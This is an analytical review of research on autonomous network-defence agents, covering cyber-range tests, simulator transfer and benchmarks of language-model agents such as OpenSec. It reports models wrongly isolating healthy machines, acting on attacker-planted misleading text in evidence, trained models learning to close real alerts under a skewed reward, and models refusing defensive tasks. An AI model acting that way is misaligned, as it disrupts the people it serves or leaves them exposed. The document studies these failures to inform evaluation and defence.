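Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues trained defence agents in a simulator and then tested them on a cyber range, a network of virtual machines running real software (*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, 2026). They also published a list of what went wrong, which includes a concrete failure for each element of the virtualisation gap.

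The machines and simulated users behaved in ways the designers had not expected. At first the agents could delete a compromised user account, but the attacker usually took over the root account, which has full control of a machine, and deleting that account broke the machine. The simulated users could switch computers on, as office workers can, so they turned machines back on after an agent had shut them down. The researchers removed this ability, which made the test easier to run but less like an office. A defender could shut the attacker out completely in the simulator, but not in the range, where a technical mistake left the attacker's starting machine without monitoring software. No defender could see or contain that machine, so the attacker could keep scanning from it for the whole episode.

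The modelling gap can be harder to notice, because an agent may appear to work. In *ARENA*, Barbieri, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) wrote the same ransomware intrusion into three log formats and gave the logs to two simple rule-following agents. Both agents detected all five malicious events in every format. But one format listed running programs and their network connections in separate rows, and there the first agent traced only three of the five events to the right source. The second agent, which joined the rows by process number, traced all five. A buyer who checked only detection would have missed that the first agent could not identify everything it needed to stop in that format.

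Actions can also fail without the agent detecting it. In the range, the first version of the blocking action cut a machine off from the rest of the network, including the part that collected alerts, so the agent could no longer monitor the machines it blocked. Some commands never ran because a queue was full, but the agents treated every command as successful.

Timing also differs between simulators and working networks. A simulator normally gives the agent an up-to-date observation at each step, but in the range, alerts sometimes arrived about machines that the agent had already shut down. Real actions also take different lengths of time. In *FOE-Dreamer*, Du and Kiekintveld (2026) measured two to six seconds for a reboot and under a second for an isolation on a smaller test network. Their agent learned to prefer isolation when either action would work, which it could not have learned in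 a simulator where each action took one step.

*Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest failure of reward as a measure. The researchers modified the network from the second CAGE challenge to include a database server, a front-end server and an authentication server, and deliberately left all three out of the reward. An agent trained on that reward scored −588, while one that only watched scored −3,199. But the attacker did the same damage to the three servers in both cases, 0.61 on the researchers' scale. A firm that accidentally left a server out of its reward could get an agent that scores very well but protects that server no better than one that only watches.

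### Two hours under attack on 37 machines

The range study by Nyberg and colleagues is the largest test of this kind that they could find. They built a network of 37 virtual machines on Crate, a cyber range run by the Swedish Defence Research Agency. Earlier studies that tested learned defenders on real software had used fewer than ten. The network served an imaginary organisation that tracked maintenance, bought spare parts and recorded salaries. Simulated staff exchanged emails, opened files and used internal websites, and a simulated administrator occasionally logged in to machines remotely.

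The attacker was Lore, a program that automates attacks for exercises. In its guided setting, Lore attacked only machines on the fastest route to the payroll server. In its exploratory setting, it chose targets more randomly and could use more techniques. Each attack lasted two hours, about as long as Lore needed to reach its goals when nobody defended the network.

Every 30 seconds the defender received any new alerts and could take one action. It could switch a machine off or block the machine's traffic to other parts of the network, and it had no command to reverse either. The researchers ran 134 episodes, about 30 for each of four automated defenders:

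- one did nothing;
- one followed a simple rule and contained whatever an alert pointed to;
- one used a policy learned from two million simulated steps;
- one learned in the same way, but with a 1% rate of false alerts and a 1% rate of missed ones added to its training.

Five people with experience analysing logs also did the task. They worked from a dashboard and sent the same two commands through a web form.

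An outside party rated each type of machine from 1 to 5 for confidentiality (*C*), integrity (*I*) and availability (*A*), which stand for the harm done if someone reads its data, alters its data or makes it unusable. The cost at step *t* is

*r*ₜ = Σ (*C* + *I*) over machines the attacker controls + Σ *A* over machines switched off + ½ Σ *A* over machines blocked.

The defender incurs a penalty for every machine the attacker has taken and for every machine the defender itself has put out of use, with half the penalty for blocking. The total penalty is the sum of *r*ₜ over the episode. The researchers report it as a negative score, so the best possible score is zero.

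An office computer has ratings of 2, 5 and 5, so the penalty is 7 points a step once the attacker controls it, 5 once the defender orders it off and 2.5 once the defender blocks it. Two hours contain 240 steps of 30 seconds, so the penalty for switching off one healthy office computer at the start is 5 × 240 = 1,200 points.

### Why doing nothing often beat the automated defenders

These are the average scores with simulated users present. Each total is the harm done by the attack plus the harm done by the defender's own containment.

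| Defender | Exploratory: total | Attack | Containment | Guided: total | Attack | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | −10,875 | −10,875 | 0 | −2,883 | −2,883 | 0 |
| Simple rule | −12,157 | −2,050 | −10,107 | −9,525 | −1,479 | −8,046 |
| Learned, clean training | −14,270 | −1,815 | −12,456 | −13,205 | −1,435 | −11,770 |
| Learned, noisy training | −8,597 | −3,032 | −5,565 | −5,812 | −1,655 | −4,157 |
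| People | −2,875 | −1,806 | −1,069 | −2,956 | −2,141 | −815 |

All the automated defenders that acted were good at stopping Lore, but they contained too much, which lost them points. Against the exploratory attacker, they reduced the points lost to the attack by between 72% and 83%. The agent with clean training lost the fewest points to attacks of any automated defender but had the worst totals in the table. Against the guided attacker, it lost 11,770 points to containment, equal to the penalty for keeping about ten office computers switched off for the full two hours.

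False alerts explain most of this. When the researchers ran the network with no attacker, each kind of alert appeared falsely in an average of 1.7% of steps without users and 3.3% with them. With users, a defender can therefore expect about eight false alerts of each of the eleven kinds in 240 steps. Under the guided attack, adding users raised the total cost by 80% for the agent with noisy training, 101% for the simple rule and 109% for the agent with clean training. For the last two, the cost of the attack itself also rose, perhaps because Lore gained time while they dealt with false alerts.

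The two learned agents differed only in whether their simulator training included errors in the alerts. Against the guided attacker, the agent trained with errors lost 5,812 points and the other lost 13,205. The 1% error rate used in training was less than a third of the rate measured in the range with users, so an obvious next test would be to train an agent at the measured rate.

The penalty for taking machines offline explains the rest. In its guided setting Lore took few valuable machines, so an undefended network lost only 2,883 points, the same as for keeping 2.4 office computers switched off throughout. A defender had to stop the attack while losing fewer points than that, and since no command could reverse a shutdown, each early mistake used up much of the allowance. On a working network, staff would normally reconnect a healthy machine well within two hours. The scoring therefore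 probably overstates the harm of shutting down a healthy machine in a well-staffed organisation, though perhaps not in one that leaves the agent unattended overnight.

Nyberg and colleagues also worked out how the ranking would change at other prices. Against the guided attacker, they estimate that attacks would have to cost roughly 30% more before any of the agents was worth using. Against the exploratory attacker, attacks could cost 30% less and a learned agent would still beat doing nothing. The first figure roughly fits the runs without users. With users present, the averages in the table imply a much higher threshold. If *k* is the factor by which attacks become more costly, the best learned agent breaks even when

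1,655*k* + 4,157 = 2,883*k*,

which gives *k* ≈ 3.4. An organisation would have to consider a stolen machine more than three times as bad as the ratings suggest, relative to an outage, before it preferred this agent to no defender at all.

The best agent's win against the exploratory attacker is also less certain than the averages suggest. With users present, it led by an average of 2,278 points, but its scores had a standard deviation of 4,745. If its 30 or so episodes were split evenly between the two attackers, with and without users, that average comes from seven or eight runs, and the standard error of the lead is about 1,700 points. It also led without users, which makes chance a less likely explanation but does not rule it out. Its defeat against the guided attacker is clear because the scores in those runs varied much less.

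The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning can outperform a simple hand-written rule, and the agent with noisy training did so in every condition. The agent with clean training lost to the same rule in every condition, so learning in a simulator was not enough by itself to beat it.

### What five people can show

Three people faced the guided attacker and scored −2,372, −2,999 and −3,497. Two faced the exploratory attacker and scored −2,617 and −3,133. Five people are too few to estimate how well security staff do in general or whether one attacker was harder for them. Those who faced the guided attacker averaged 73 points worse than an undefended network, but their scores differed from each other by far more than that, so we can't tell whether they did better than no defence at all.

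Still, the gap between people and agents is too large to dismiss. Against the guided attacker, the lowest-scoring person beat the best learned agent's average by more than 2,300 points, over three times the standard deviation of that agent's scores. In those runs, the people let Lore do somewhat more damage than the agents did, but spent between a fifth and a fourteenth as much on containment.

It is less clear why the people did better than the agents. The people could read the logs on the dashboard, while the agents received only alerts that software had already sorted into kinds of attack. The researchers had designed that sorting to miss as little as possible, which meant more false alerts. Some of the human advantage may therefore come from better information, which engineers could also give to an agent. The people were also attending to a single exercise for two hours, and an analyst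 with several hundred other alerts to read might do much worse.

### New networks and new attackers

A defender can fail on a network that differs only slightly from the one it trained on. In *Beyond CAGE*, Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022) showed this with six learned defenders they had entered in the second CAGE challenge. Their best entry, which came second in the contest, lost about 57 points in total on the original network and 172 after the researchers swapped two servers' names and operating systems. Giving the attacker extra routes raised the loss only to 71.

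The cause was the format of the agents' observations. CybORG gave them a fixed list of bits in which each position referred to one machine, so they learned facts about positions that were no longer true after the swap. They probably also kept setting up decoys that no longer suited the servers' operating systems.

Learned defenders can do worse against an unfamiliar attacker even when it is weaker. Wolk and colleagues changed one of the scripted attackers so that it sometimes wasted a turn on a machine it already held. An undefended network lost 972 points to the old version and 794 to the new one, but five of the six learned defenders lost between 11% and 65% more to the new version. They still did far better than the simple defenders supplied with the contest.

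More recent agents avoid the problem of fixed positions by describing a network as a graph of machines and connections, as KEEP does in CAGE 4. The learned agents in the Swedish study receive each machine's type and relations but not its name, so they can work with a changing number of machines without retraining. Before each episode, Nyberg and colleagues removed machines at random from a set of three, and this had no significant effect on any defender's score. The test was mild because the guided attacker was not heading for those machines.

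Four papers from October and November 2026 deal with transfer or adaptation, but they test different things. Mujtaba and colleagues tested their defenders against three attackers that were not used in training and that go straight for particular servers. In *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026) kept the network from the second CAGE challenge and gave the attacker new abilities. In *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) moved agents from one simulator to others without retraining them, but those agents attack networks rather than defend them. Du and Kiekintveld trained and tested on the same emulated network against the same two attackers.

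| Study | Where the test took place | New network? | New attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mujtaba and colleagues | Simulator, 16 to 61 machines | No, they retrained at each size | Yes |
| Potteiger and colleagues | Simulator | No | Yes |
| Saika and colleagues | Several simulators | Yes, for attacking agents only | Not applicable |
| Du and Kiekintveld | Eight machines running real software | No | No |
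| Nyberg and colleagues (September) | 37 machines running real software | Slightly, with a few machines removed | Yes, Lore replaced the simulator's attackers |

None of the four later papers tests a defender on a network it was not trained for, as a customer would be doing on the day of installation.

The results with new attackers are fairly encouraging. Mujtaba and colleagues tested an agent that switches to a second policy, which favours protective actions, when it detects that the attacker has hit an important server. Against an unfamiliar attacker that went directly for confidential data, this cut the damage score from 0.83 to 0.17. An agent trained with a large bonus for protecting those servers scored 0.01.

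Network size was a bigger obstacle than novelty. When the bonus covered all three kinds of server, the trained agent chose a protective action in 89% of steps on the 16-machine network but only 6% on the 46-machine network, even though the researchers had trained it afresh for that network. The switching agent stayed at about 51% on both, but on the larger network it scored −11,206 on the ordinary reward, worse than the −8,343 of a defender that only watched. As in the Swedish study, an agent can protect what it was told to protect and still leave the network worse off by its owner's measure.

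Saika and colleagues wrote software that converts one simulator's observations and actions into another's. With it, an attacking agent that won 60.5% of episodes in its original simulator won 45.2% in a second one. An agent transferred without the conversion won 13.5%. These results show how much transfer between simulators depends on conversion, but they provide little evidence about defenders. For machines running real software, the researchers compared only the mix of actions that agents chose and left full tests to later work. Agents can choose a similar mix of actions and still have very different success rates, so this is weak evidence of transfer.

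### The case for simulators and the case against

Safety is the strongest reason to train in a simulator, because each mistaken isolation on a working network would cut off a real user. Simulators are also faster. The learned agents in the Swedish study trained on two million steps, which would have taken almost two years on the range at one step every 30 seconds. Wolk and colleagues add that simulators run on modest hardware.

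Repetition matters as much for testing as for training. Mujtaba and colleagues could train five agents for each method and run each one for 100 episodes, while the averages in the range study come from only a few runs. Other researchers can also download a simulator and check the results, and they found the faults in CAGE 4 this way. They cannot rerun the Swedish experiment because Nyberg and colleagues are not free to share the network or Lore. Nyberg and colleagues have, however, published their logs and much of their code.

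Du and Kiekintveld, however, argue that simulators leave out the things that make defence difficult, such as user habits, slow logins, actions that only partly succeed and services that depend on one another. They cite a 2021 report by CybORG's developers, in which policies trained in simulation succeeded only 66% of the time on matching emulated machines. Du and Kiekintveld instead trained their agent on real software from the start, running eight copies of an eight-machine network for three days. The agent learned partly by practising on its own predictions of what the network would do next. Against a cautious attacker, it lost 48 points per episode, compared with 102 for the better of two standard learning methods, 138 for a set of expert rules and 178 for doing nothing.

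In three days, eight copies can run at most about 4,000 episodes, far fewer than the millions that some methods need. However, the copies were still emulated, with scripted users and attackers. During training, the researchers also told part of the system what the attacker had done at each step, which no working network can do with a live intruder. A firm that wanted to do the same would have to build copies of its own network and attack them.

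Tests on real software can also give misleading results. For several rounds of the Swedish study, Lore malfunctioned and launched hardly any attacks. The researchers credited their defenders with stopping it, and found the fault only when the defender that does nothing performed just as well. After that, they began each day by checking that Lore could succeed unopposed.

Hicks and colleagues recommend that designers start with the smallest simulation that keeps the essential problem, then check that its observations and actions match those of real software before enlarging it. Britain's defence laboratory, Dstl, has followed a similar route, moving an agent from a simulator called PrimAITE to PalisAIDE, a test system that includes physical hardware. Hicks and colleagues relay a report of some success there, after a great deal of engineering. On present evidence, a simulator is a reasonable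 place to train agents and reject bad ones, but a good score in one is a weak reason to let an agent isolate machines on a hospital's network.

An organisation can measure how often an agent would wrongly take containment action on its network without giving the agent any power to act. Nyberg and colleagues found their false-alert rates by running the range without an attacker. A firm could similarly have an agent record the containment actions it would have taken over a few ordinary weeks. Unless an undetected intruder was present, every recorded action would have been wrongful containment, and the firm could work out whom each one would have cut off. The record would not show whether the agent can stop an attack, or what staff would do when they lost the use of their computers.

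## Containment errors by language-model agents

Recording what an agent would have isolated on a quiet network measures how often it would wrongly contain healthy machines. It can't measure how often the agent would leave a real intruder alone, because quiet weeks contain few intruders. Agents built on language models make both errors, sometimes in the same incident. They also come without reward weights that a buyer could inspect, so the practical way to learn how they balance the two errors is to put them in an incident and count how often they make each one.

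A defender has to identify the stolen account or infected machine from the records, choose a response that stops the intruder without too much disruption, such as resetting one password when that is enough, and hold back while the evidence is weak. An agent can be good at one of these and bad at another. For example, it might correctly identify the infected laptop but also isolate two healthy ones. A single overall score would hide this difference, and a test that only checks whether the agent identified the infected laptop would miss it.

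### Four ways to count

Wrongful containment can be counted in two ways. One is the share of episodes in which the agent contained at least one thing that was not compromised. The other is the share of its containment actions that hit something not compromised. The first number is usually much larger. If an agent takes *n* containment actions in an episode and each is wrong with probability *q*, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one error is

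1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

With five actions and a 30% error rate, that is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

Missed containment means that the agent never contained a real intrusion. Time to first containment is the number of steps before the agent's first containment action, whether right or wrong. The last measure is the share of containment actions preceded by trusted evidence, meaning that the agent had already read a reliable record about the machine, account or domain it acted against.

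Each measure is easy to satisfy alone, because an agent can avoid every wrongful containment by never acting, or avoid missing anything by isolating the whole network.

### OpenSec's simulated incident

OpenSec, released in January 2026, reports all of these except missed containment, which readers can partly infer from its results. *Frontier security agents lack restraint* (Barnes, 2026) describes how it works. Each episode simulates one attack with five stages: a phishing email, the use of stolen credentials, movement to another machine, access to data and an attempt to send the data out. A second language model plays the attacker, and fixed rules determine which stage can follow which.

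The defender has 15 steps. At each step it can search the logs, open an email or an alert, isolate a machine, block an internet domain, reset a user's account or hand in its final report. The attack continues while the defender investigates.

A program with access to the true facts calculates the score and gives credit for containment only if the agent carried it out. The agent gains 1 point for each attack detail it identifies correctly and 1 for each correct containment. It loses half a point for each detail it leaves unknown, half a point for each wrongful containment, 2 points each time it acts on misleading text that the attacker planted, and 0.1 points for each step. There is no penalty for missed containment. According to *The OpenSec Incident Response Calibration Index* (2026), the project's leaderboard, the penalty for wrongful containment is at most 1 point for each type of action.

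Barnes first ran four models through 40 episodes each and had added four more by 19 February. The first four rows show the January models.

| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with wrongful containment | Wrongful actions per correct action | Actions after trusted evidence | Steps to first containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 0.45 | 37.5% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 0.42 | 54.2% | 9.0 |
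| Gemini 3 Flash | 75% | 57.5% | 0.44 | 42.9% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 0.44 | 39.2% | 10.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 97.5% | 0.79 | 62.6% | 7.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% | 0.39 | 72.2% | 9.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 97.5% | 60% | 0.21 | 35.2% | 4.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 52.5% | 45% | 0.69 | 26.7% | 10.6 |

Every model identified the real threat when it acted. Barnes concludes that they can detect attacks but lack restraint.

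### What the percentages mean

The 82.5% for GPT-5.2 is the share of its episodes (33 of 40) that included at least one wrongful containment. The share of its containment actions that were wrongful was lower, about 31% (0.45 / 1.45), if its ratio of 0.45 wrongful actions to each correct one covers all its episodes together. The two measures can also rank models differently. Sonnet 4.6 made at least one error in more than twice as many episodes as Kimi K2.5, but a smaller share of its actions were wrong (28% against 41%).

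Every OpenSec episode contains a real attack, so some containment was always justified, even though Barnes introduces the percentages as episodes that the models "should have left alone". The errors were unjustified containment in addition to the justified kind. OpenSec therefore doesn't show what these models would do when there is no intruder, which is the situation on most days in most organisations.

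When Sonnet 4.5 took containment action, it was about as likely as the other January models to contain something healthy. It acted in 25 of its 40 episodes, and 18 of those (72%) included a wrongful containment. The same calculation gives 70% for DeepSeek v3.2, 77% for Gemini 3 Flash and 82.5% for GPT-5.2. Sonnet 4.5 seems the most restrained of these models because it took no containment action in its other 15 episodes.

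In the 15 episodes without containment, Sonnet 4.5 investigated for 11 to 15 steps and then submitted a report, and the attacker reached the final stage every time. These are missed containments by any definition. How much damage earlier action would have prevented is less clear, because in the example episodes that Barnes published, the attack runs to its last stage whatever the defender does.

Forty episodes leave wide margins of error. The 95% confidence interval for the rate of wrongful containment is about 31% to 60% for Sonnet 4.5 and about 68% to 91% for GPT-5.2. The difference between them is unlikely to be due to chance, but the interval for Gemini 3 Flash, 42% to 72%, overlaps with both. Barnes gives the number of standard evaluation scenarios as 20 in one place and 40 in another. If there were 20 and each model attempted every one twice, the second attempt may have added little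 information. In the worst case, where both attempts always had the same outcome, the intervals would widen to 26–66% for Sonnet 4.5 and 61–93% for GPT-5.2.

The results also depend on the settings. According to the leaderboard's notes, Barnes limited replies to 600 tokens (roughly 450 words) and ran Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 without extended reasoning, which is their default. A supplier building a product would probably allow longer replies and more reasoning.

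### Does checking evidence first prevent mistakes?

The leaderboard ranks models by the share of their actions that followed trusted evidence. Barnes reasonably argues that an agent which contains the right machine without checking was lucky and will eventually contain the wrong one just as confidently. But in these results, the two models that checked most often, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, also had wrongful containments in the most episodes.

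The likely reason is that the measure depends only on whether the agent had read a trusted record about its target, so even a log entry showing ordinary activity would count. A better measure would require the record to give grounds for suspicion, but someone would then have to judge those grounds. CAGE 4's auditors had the same difficulty when they tried to decide which of KEEP's Restores were justified.

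GPT-5.2 repeatedly made the mistake of isolating the machine that the attacker was likely to move to next and blocking harmless domains used for billing and human resources. All eight models opened their investigations with a log search, then an alert, then an email. Barnes suspects that the models learned standard security procedures from their training text and apply them whether or not the evidence fits, and that later training rewarded helpfulness but not restraint. The pattern of errors supports the explanation about learned procedures, but the claim about later training is a guess, since most of the companies do not publish how they train their models.

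### What the scoring encourages

If an action is correct with probability *p*, its expected score in OpenSec, before the small charge per step, is

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 0.5,

which is positive when *p* is above one third. The limit on penalties weakens even this. After two wrongful isolations, further isolations cost nothing. An agent that isolated every machine would gain 1 point for the compromised one and lose 1 for all the healthy ones, and so would score the same on containment as an agent that did nothing.

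Barnes deliberately left missed containment unpenalised to stop agents from earning high scores by containing everything. But penalties are capped, so containing everything already loses an agent few points. Because missed containment is not penalised, an agent that investigates sensibly but runs out of time also gets the same score as one that never intended to act, as long as both identify the same details in the same number of steps.

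None of this explains the eight models' behaviour, because their makers did not train them on OpenSec's score, but it matters for anyone who does train a model on it. Barnes trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on the score. The trained model took containment action in 75% of episodes and took wrong containment action in 70%. Barnes takes this as a sign that the score taught the model to act without checking. However, Barnes compares the trained model with Sonnet 4.5 rather than with Qwen3-4B before training, so the comparison can't show whether training made the model worse.

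OpenSec also measures how often models acted on misleading text that the attacker had planted in the evidence. For the crudest of three grades of text, the rate was between 0% and 7.5%. For the middle grade, it was 15% to 25% among the January models, 45% for Opus 4.6 and 42.5% for Sonnet 4.6. The most elaborate grade worked less often, at most 15% of the time. A model's rate of wrongful containment poorly predicted how often it acted on planted text.

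All eight models have since been replaced, and there seem to be no published OpenSec results for their successors. The successors can't be assumed to do better, because in the February results Sonnet 4.6 had wrongful containments in about twice as many episodes as Sonnet 4.5. Later tests of newer models mostly measure other abilities.

### Tests of finding the threat

Chona, Kozlov and Kumar (2026), in *Cyber Defense Benchmark*, gave five models a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records and asked them to mark the times of malicious events, without hints about what to look for. The records came from 106 real attack procedures, combined into simulated campaigns. The best model, Opus 4.6, marked an average of 3.8% of the malicious events. To pass, a model had to find at least half of the events for every type of attacker activity, and Opus 4.6 did so for five of thirteen types. Its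 average could still be this low if most of the events belonged to types in which it found almost nothing. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* reports a larger round with 11 models, in which no model passed either, and names the security company Simbian as the benchmark's developer.

Models do far better when someone gives them the right questions. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) gave models 31 questions from a training exercise about a defaced website and a ransomware infection, along with the original logs to search. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the available points, two versions of GPT-5.6 earned 92.1% and 91.4%, and Claude Fable 5 earned 88.4%. For 23 of the questions, the researchers supplied context from earlier ones, as the original exercise did. The exercise has also been public since 2017, and some models could answer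 questions without looking at the logs, presumably because they had seen the answers in training.

These two results are compatible because the question "Which address scanned the website?" reveals that a scan happened. An agent monitoring a network gets no such hint, so the 3.8% figure is more relevant to unattended use, although it comes from older models.

*Open Security Benchmark* (Engelberg, Arenzon and Goldberg, 2026) covers an earlier stage of the work, in which an organisation checks its own weaknesses. The agent receives a read-only copy of an invented company's accounts, permissions and settings, and answers questions about them, either by searching a database or through the interfaces of the company's software suppliers. The first two sets of questions concern identity and access. The researchers grade most criteria as 0, 0.5 or 1 and report each separately. They want to extend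 the benchmark to repairs eventually. An agent that knows which accounts run scheduled jobs could avoid suspending those accounts by mistake, but the benchmark doesn't test whether it would.

### Tests of choosing a response

Planning a response seems harder than finding the problem. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 23 models each investigate copies of ten compromised machines and write reports on what had happened, with a plan for repair. Three language models graded the reports against 280 checkpoints prepared by experts. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, averaged 72.4% across detection and planning. Every model scored lower on planning than on detection, with the largest gap, 34.7 percentage points, for GPT-5.5. Models tended to propose the obvious first repair and omit the rest, and none found and fixed everything on any machine.

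An incomplete plan counts as missed containment, because an intruder who loses one way in can return by another. Wang and colleagues' test does not measure wrongful containment, because all ten machines were compromised and nobody carried out the plans. A plan that would have stopped a healthy service for a day therefore causes no outage in the test.

Cai, DeStefano and colleagues propose a more complete exercise, SOC-bench, in *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (2026). They modelled it on the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel supplier. It has five linked tasks: detecting the attack early, examining the damaged files, working out what data left the network, tracing the attackers' methods and recommending containment. So far they have published the design but no results for models.

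Cai and colleagues grade only outcomes, not how the agent reached them, because a good AI system might work differently from a human team. This conflicts with Barnes's view that a correct isolation without prior evidence is a warning sign. Cai and colleagues' rule is fairer for comparing finished products. But a single exercise can contain only a few containment decisions, which an agent can guess correctly, so a buyer would also want to see the agent's evidence.

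### Tests of holding back

The simplest test of a model's restraint is to show it a false alarm. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) collected 135 alerts, 80 of them false, along with the network traffic behind them. GPT-5 recognised all 80 false alerts and 52 of the 55 true ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised 73 false alerts and 54 true ones. The much smaller GPT-4o-mini recognised only 46 of the false alerts.

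Sonnet 4.5 thus rejected 91% of false alarms here but wrongly contained something in 72% of the OpenSec episodes in which it acted. The tasks differ in many ways, so the contrast is only suggestive. Still, the model judges a single alert in the first task and decides how to respond across a whole network during an attack in the second, so a high score on the first is weak evidence of performance on the second.

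GPT-5 made no errors in 80 attempts on false alerts, but that result is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3.7%. If attacks were as rare as in the base-rate example, most of the machines that an agent with that error rate contained would be healthy.

Jajodia and colleagues also gave 11 models 25 incidents to investigate, with 229 questions in total. Sonnet 4.5 did best, correctly answering an average of 81.7% of the questions per incident, but it got every question right in only 8 of the 25 incidents.

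A model that holds back can also err by dismissing a real attack. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested this in November with Gemini 4, one of the newest models in these studies. Canale simulated a large company's network, used conventional software to flag suspicious events, and let a language model decide which alerts a person would see. Over about two days, the software detected 39 attacks. Gemini 4 reduced false alarms from 32.7 to 3.3 a day but dismissed every alert for 12 of the 39 attacks (31%). An older and cheaper model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, dismissed every alert for 17 (44%).

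Canale counts the attacks that end up with no alert at all. The share of alerts closed would hide these losses, because the model is meant to close alerts. Better-prepared alerts and a fixed limit on what the model could dismiss helped a great deal. With both changes in place, Gemini 4 lost none of the 25 attacks left to its judgement, but it lost 4 of 23 when Canale repeated the test on newly generated data.

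Canale also trained a small model on a reward, and this time the incentive favoured inaction. The model gained 1 point for closing a false alarm and lost 1 for closing a real attack. Sending a real attack to a person gained 0.5, and sending a false alarm gained nothing. If an alert is real with probability *p*, closing it is the better choice when

(1 − *p*) − *p* > 0.5*p*,

which holds whenever *p* is below 0.4. Before this training, the model wrongly closed 36% of alerts for types of attack it had not seen. Afterwards, in six separate training runs, it closed between 43% and 86%. Canale thinks the reward is the likely cause but could not confirm it.

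Of all these tests, only OpenSec puts containment tools in a language model's hands during an attack.

| Test | What the model produces | Can it change anything? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSec | Containment actions and a report | Yes, it can isolate, block and reset |
| Canale | A decision to close an alert or pass it on | Only which alerts people see |
| Wang and colleagues | Reports and a repair plan | No |
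| Cai and colleagues (design only) | Findings and recommended containment | No |
| Engelberg and colleagues | Answers about a company's settings | No |
| Chona and colleagues | Times of malicious events | No |
| Jajodia and colleagues | Answers and verdicts on alerts | No |
| Kassianik and colleagues | Answers about past attacks | No |

Many other tests are of the question-and-answer kind. *ExCyTIn-Bench*, for example, has 7,542 questions about 57 tables of logs.

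### What an error costs

Kassianik and colleagues' cost-aware evaluation counts the price of running the model and of paid lookups. Opus 4.8 made 93 attempts, three at each question, for $28.80, or about 31 cents an attempt. When the researchers doubled the spending limit for DeepSeek v4 Flash, its score rose only from 73.0% to 73.9%. They conclude that choosing searches well matters more than making many of them.

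This is useful for a buyer choosing between two models that only investigate. It leaves out the time people spend reviewing the answers, and nobody suffers an outage because the model can't contain anything. For an agent that acts, those omissions would dominate. A fuller estimate of the average loss per incident is

*L* = *c* + *w* × *C* + *m* × *D*,

where *c* is the cost of running the agent, *w* the share of incidents with a wrongful containment, *C* the cost of the resulting outage, *m* the share of incidents in which the agent misses the attack, and *D* the damage that follows. A single needless shutdown of an office computer could easily cost more than a hundred investigations at 31 cents each.

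In OpenSec's results, which model has the lower loss depends on the relative size of *C* and *D*. Ignoring *c*, the loss is 0.825*C* for GPT-5.2, which always contained something, and 0.45*C* + 0.375*D* for Sonnet 4.5, which did nothing in 37.5% of episodes. These losses are equal when *C* = *D*, so a buyer who thinks a missed attack is worse than a needless outage should prefer GPT-5.2, although Barnes labels it "uncalibrated" and Sonnet 4.5 "partially calibrated". The calculation counts several wrongful containments in one episode as one and ignores that GPT-5.2 acted about six steps sooner. The break-even point is very rough because each model ran only 40 episodes.

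Models can also miss attacks because they refuse the task, which an average score doesn't show. Companies train their models to refuse requests that could help attackers, and defensive work can look similar. Kassianik and colleagues found refusals in 5 of Fable 5's 93 attempts and 2 of Opus 4.8's. When a model refuses an analyst's request, the analyst can rephrase it, but an agent working unattended might stop.

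### Ransomware in a hospital

A hypothetical case shows where these measures fall short. At 2.10 a.m., a computer on a hospital ward starts encrypting files. The agent isolates it at once, which is an easy decision. But a few minutes earlier, the computer opened an unusual connection to the records server, which every ward uses to look up patients' allergies and medicines. The agent estimates a 20% chance that the server is compromised.

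Suppose that the records system would stop for 6 hours while staff check it if the server were isolated, and for 240 hours if ransomware encrypted the server. Isolating the server now means a certain 6 hours of downtime, while never isolating it means 0.2 × 240, or 48 hours on average, so doing nothing is clearly worse.

The agent could also spend ten minutes searching the server's logs first. Assume for simplicity that the search would settle the matter. If the server is healthy, waiting costs nothing. If it is compromised, there is some probability *h* that encryption starts during those ten minutes. With *p* for the probability that the server is compromised, *C* for the short outage and *D* for the long one, waiting is better when

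*h* < (1 − *p*) × *C* / (*p* × (*D* − *C*)).

At *p* = 20%, the threshold is 4.8 / 46.8, or about 10%. If the first evidence had been stronger and *p* were 60%, the threshold would be under 2%. To decide whether to wait, an agent therefore has to estimate how fast the ransomware is moving as well as how strong its evidence is. Real log searches are often inconclusive, which makes waiting even less attractive.

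Now suppose the ransomware is spreading quickly, so *h* is 30%, and the agent isolates the server at once. That is the right decision on these numbers, but four times out of five the server will turn out to be healthy, and a test would count the isolation as a wrongful containment. The rate of wrongful containment measures how often the agent cuts off something healthy. That rate matters a great deal to patients, but it doesn't measure how often the agent makes a bad decision. To judge the decision, a reviewer needs to know what information the agent had at 2.10 and what it expected to happen next.

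The other measures have similar problems. A short time to first containment is good if *h* is 30% and bad if it is 1%. An agent that rightly skipped the log search would do worse on the share of actions preceded by trusted evidence. OpenSec's score would deduct half a point for wrongly isolating either the records server or a spare laptop, and would deduct nothing if the ransomware got through.

The length of an outage is also an imperfect measure of its harm. Six hours without records may be manageable on a quiet night if the wards have printed medicine charts, but dangerous if the emergency department is full. The agent can't account for these conditions unless somebody has given it that information.

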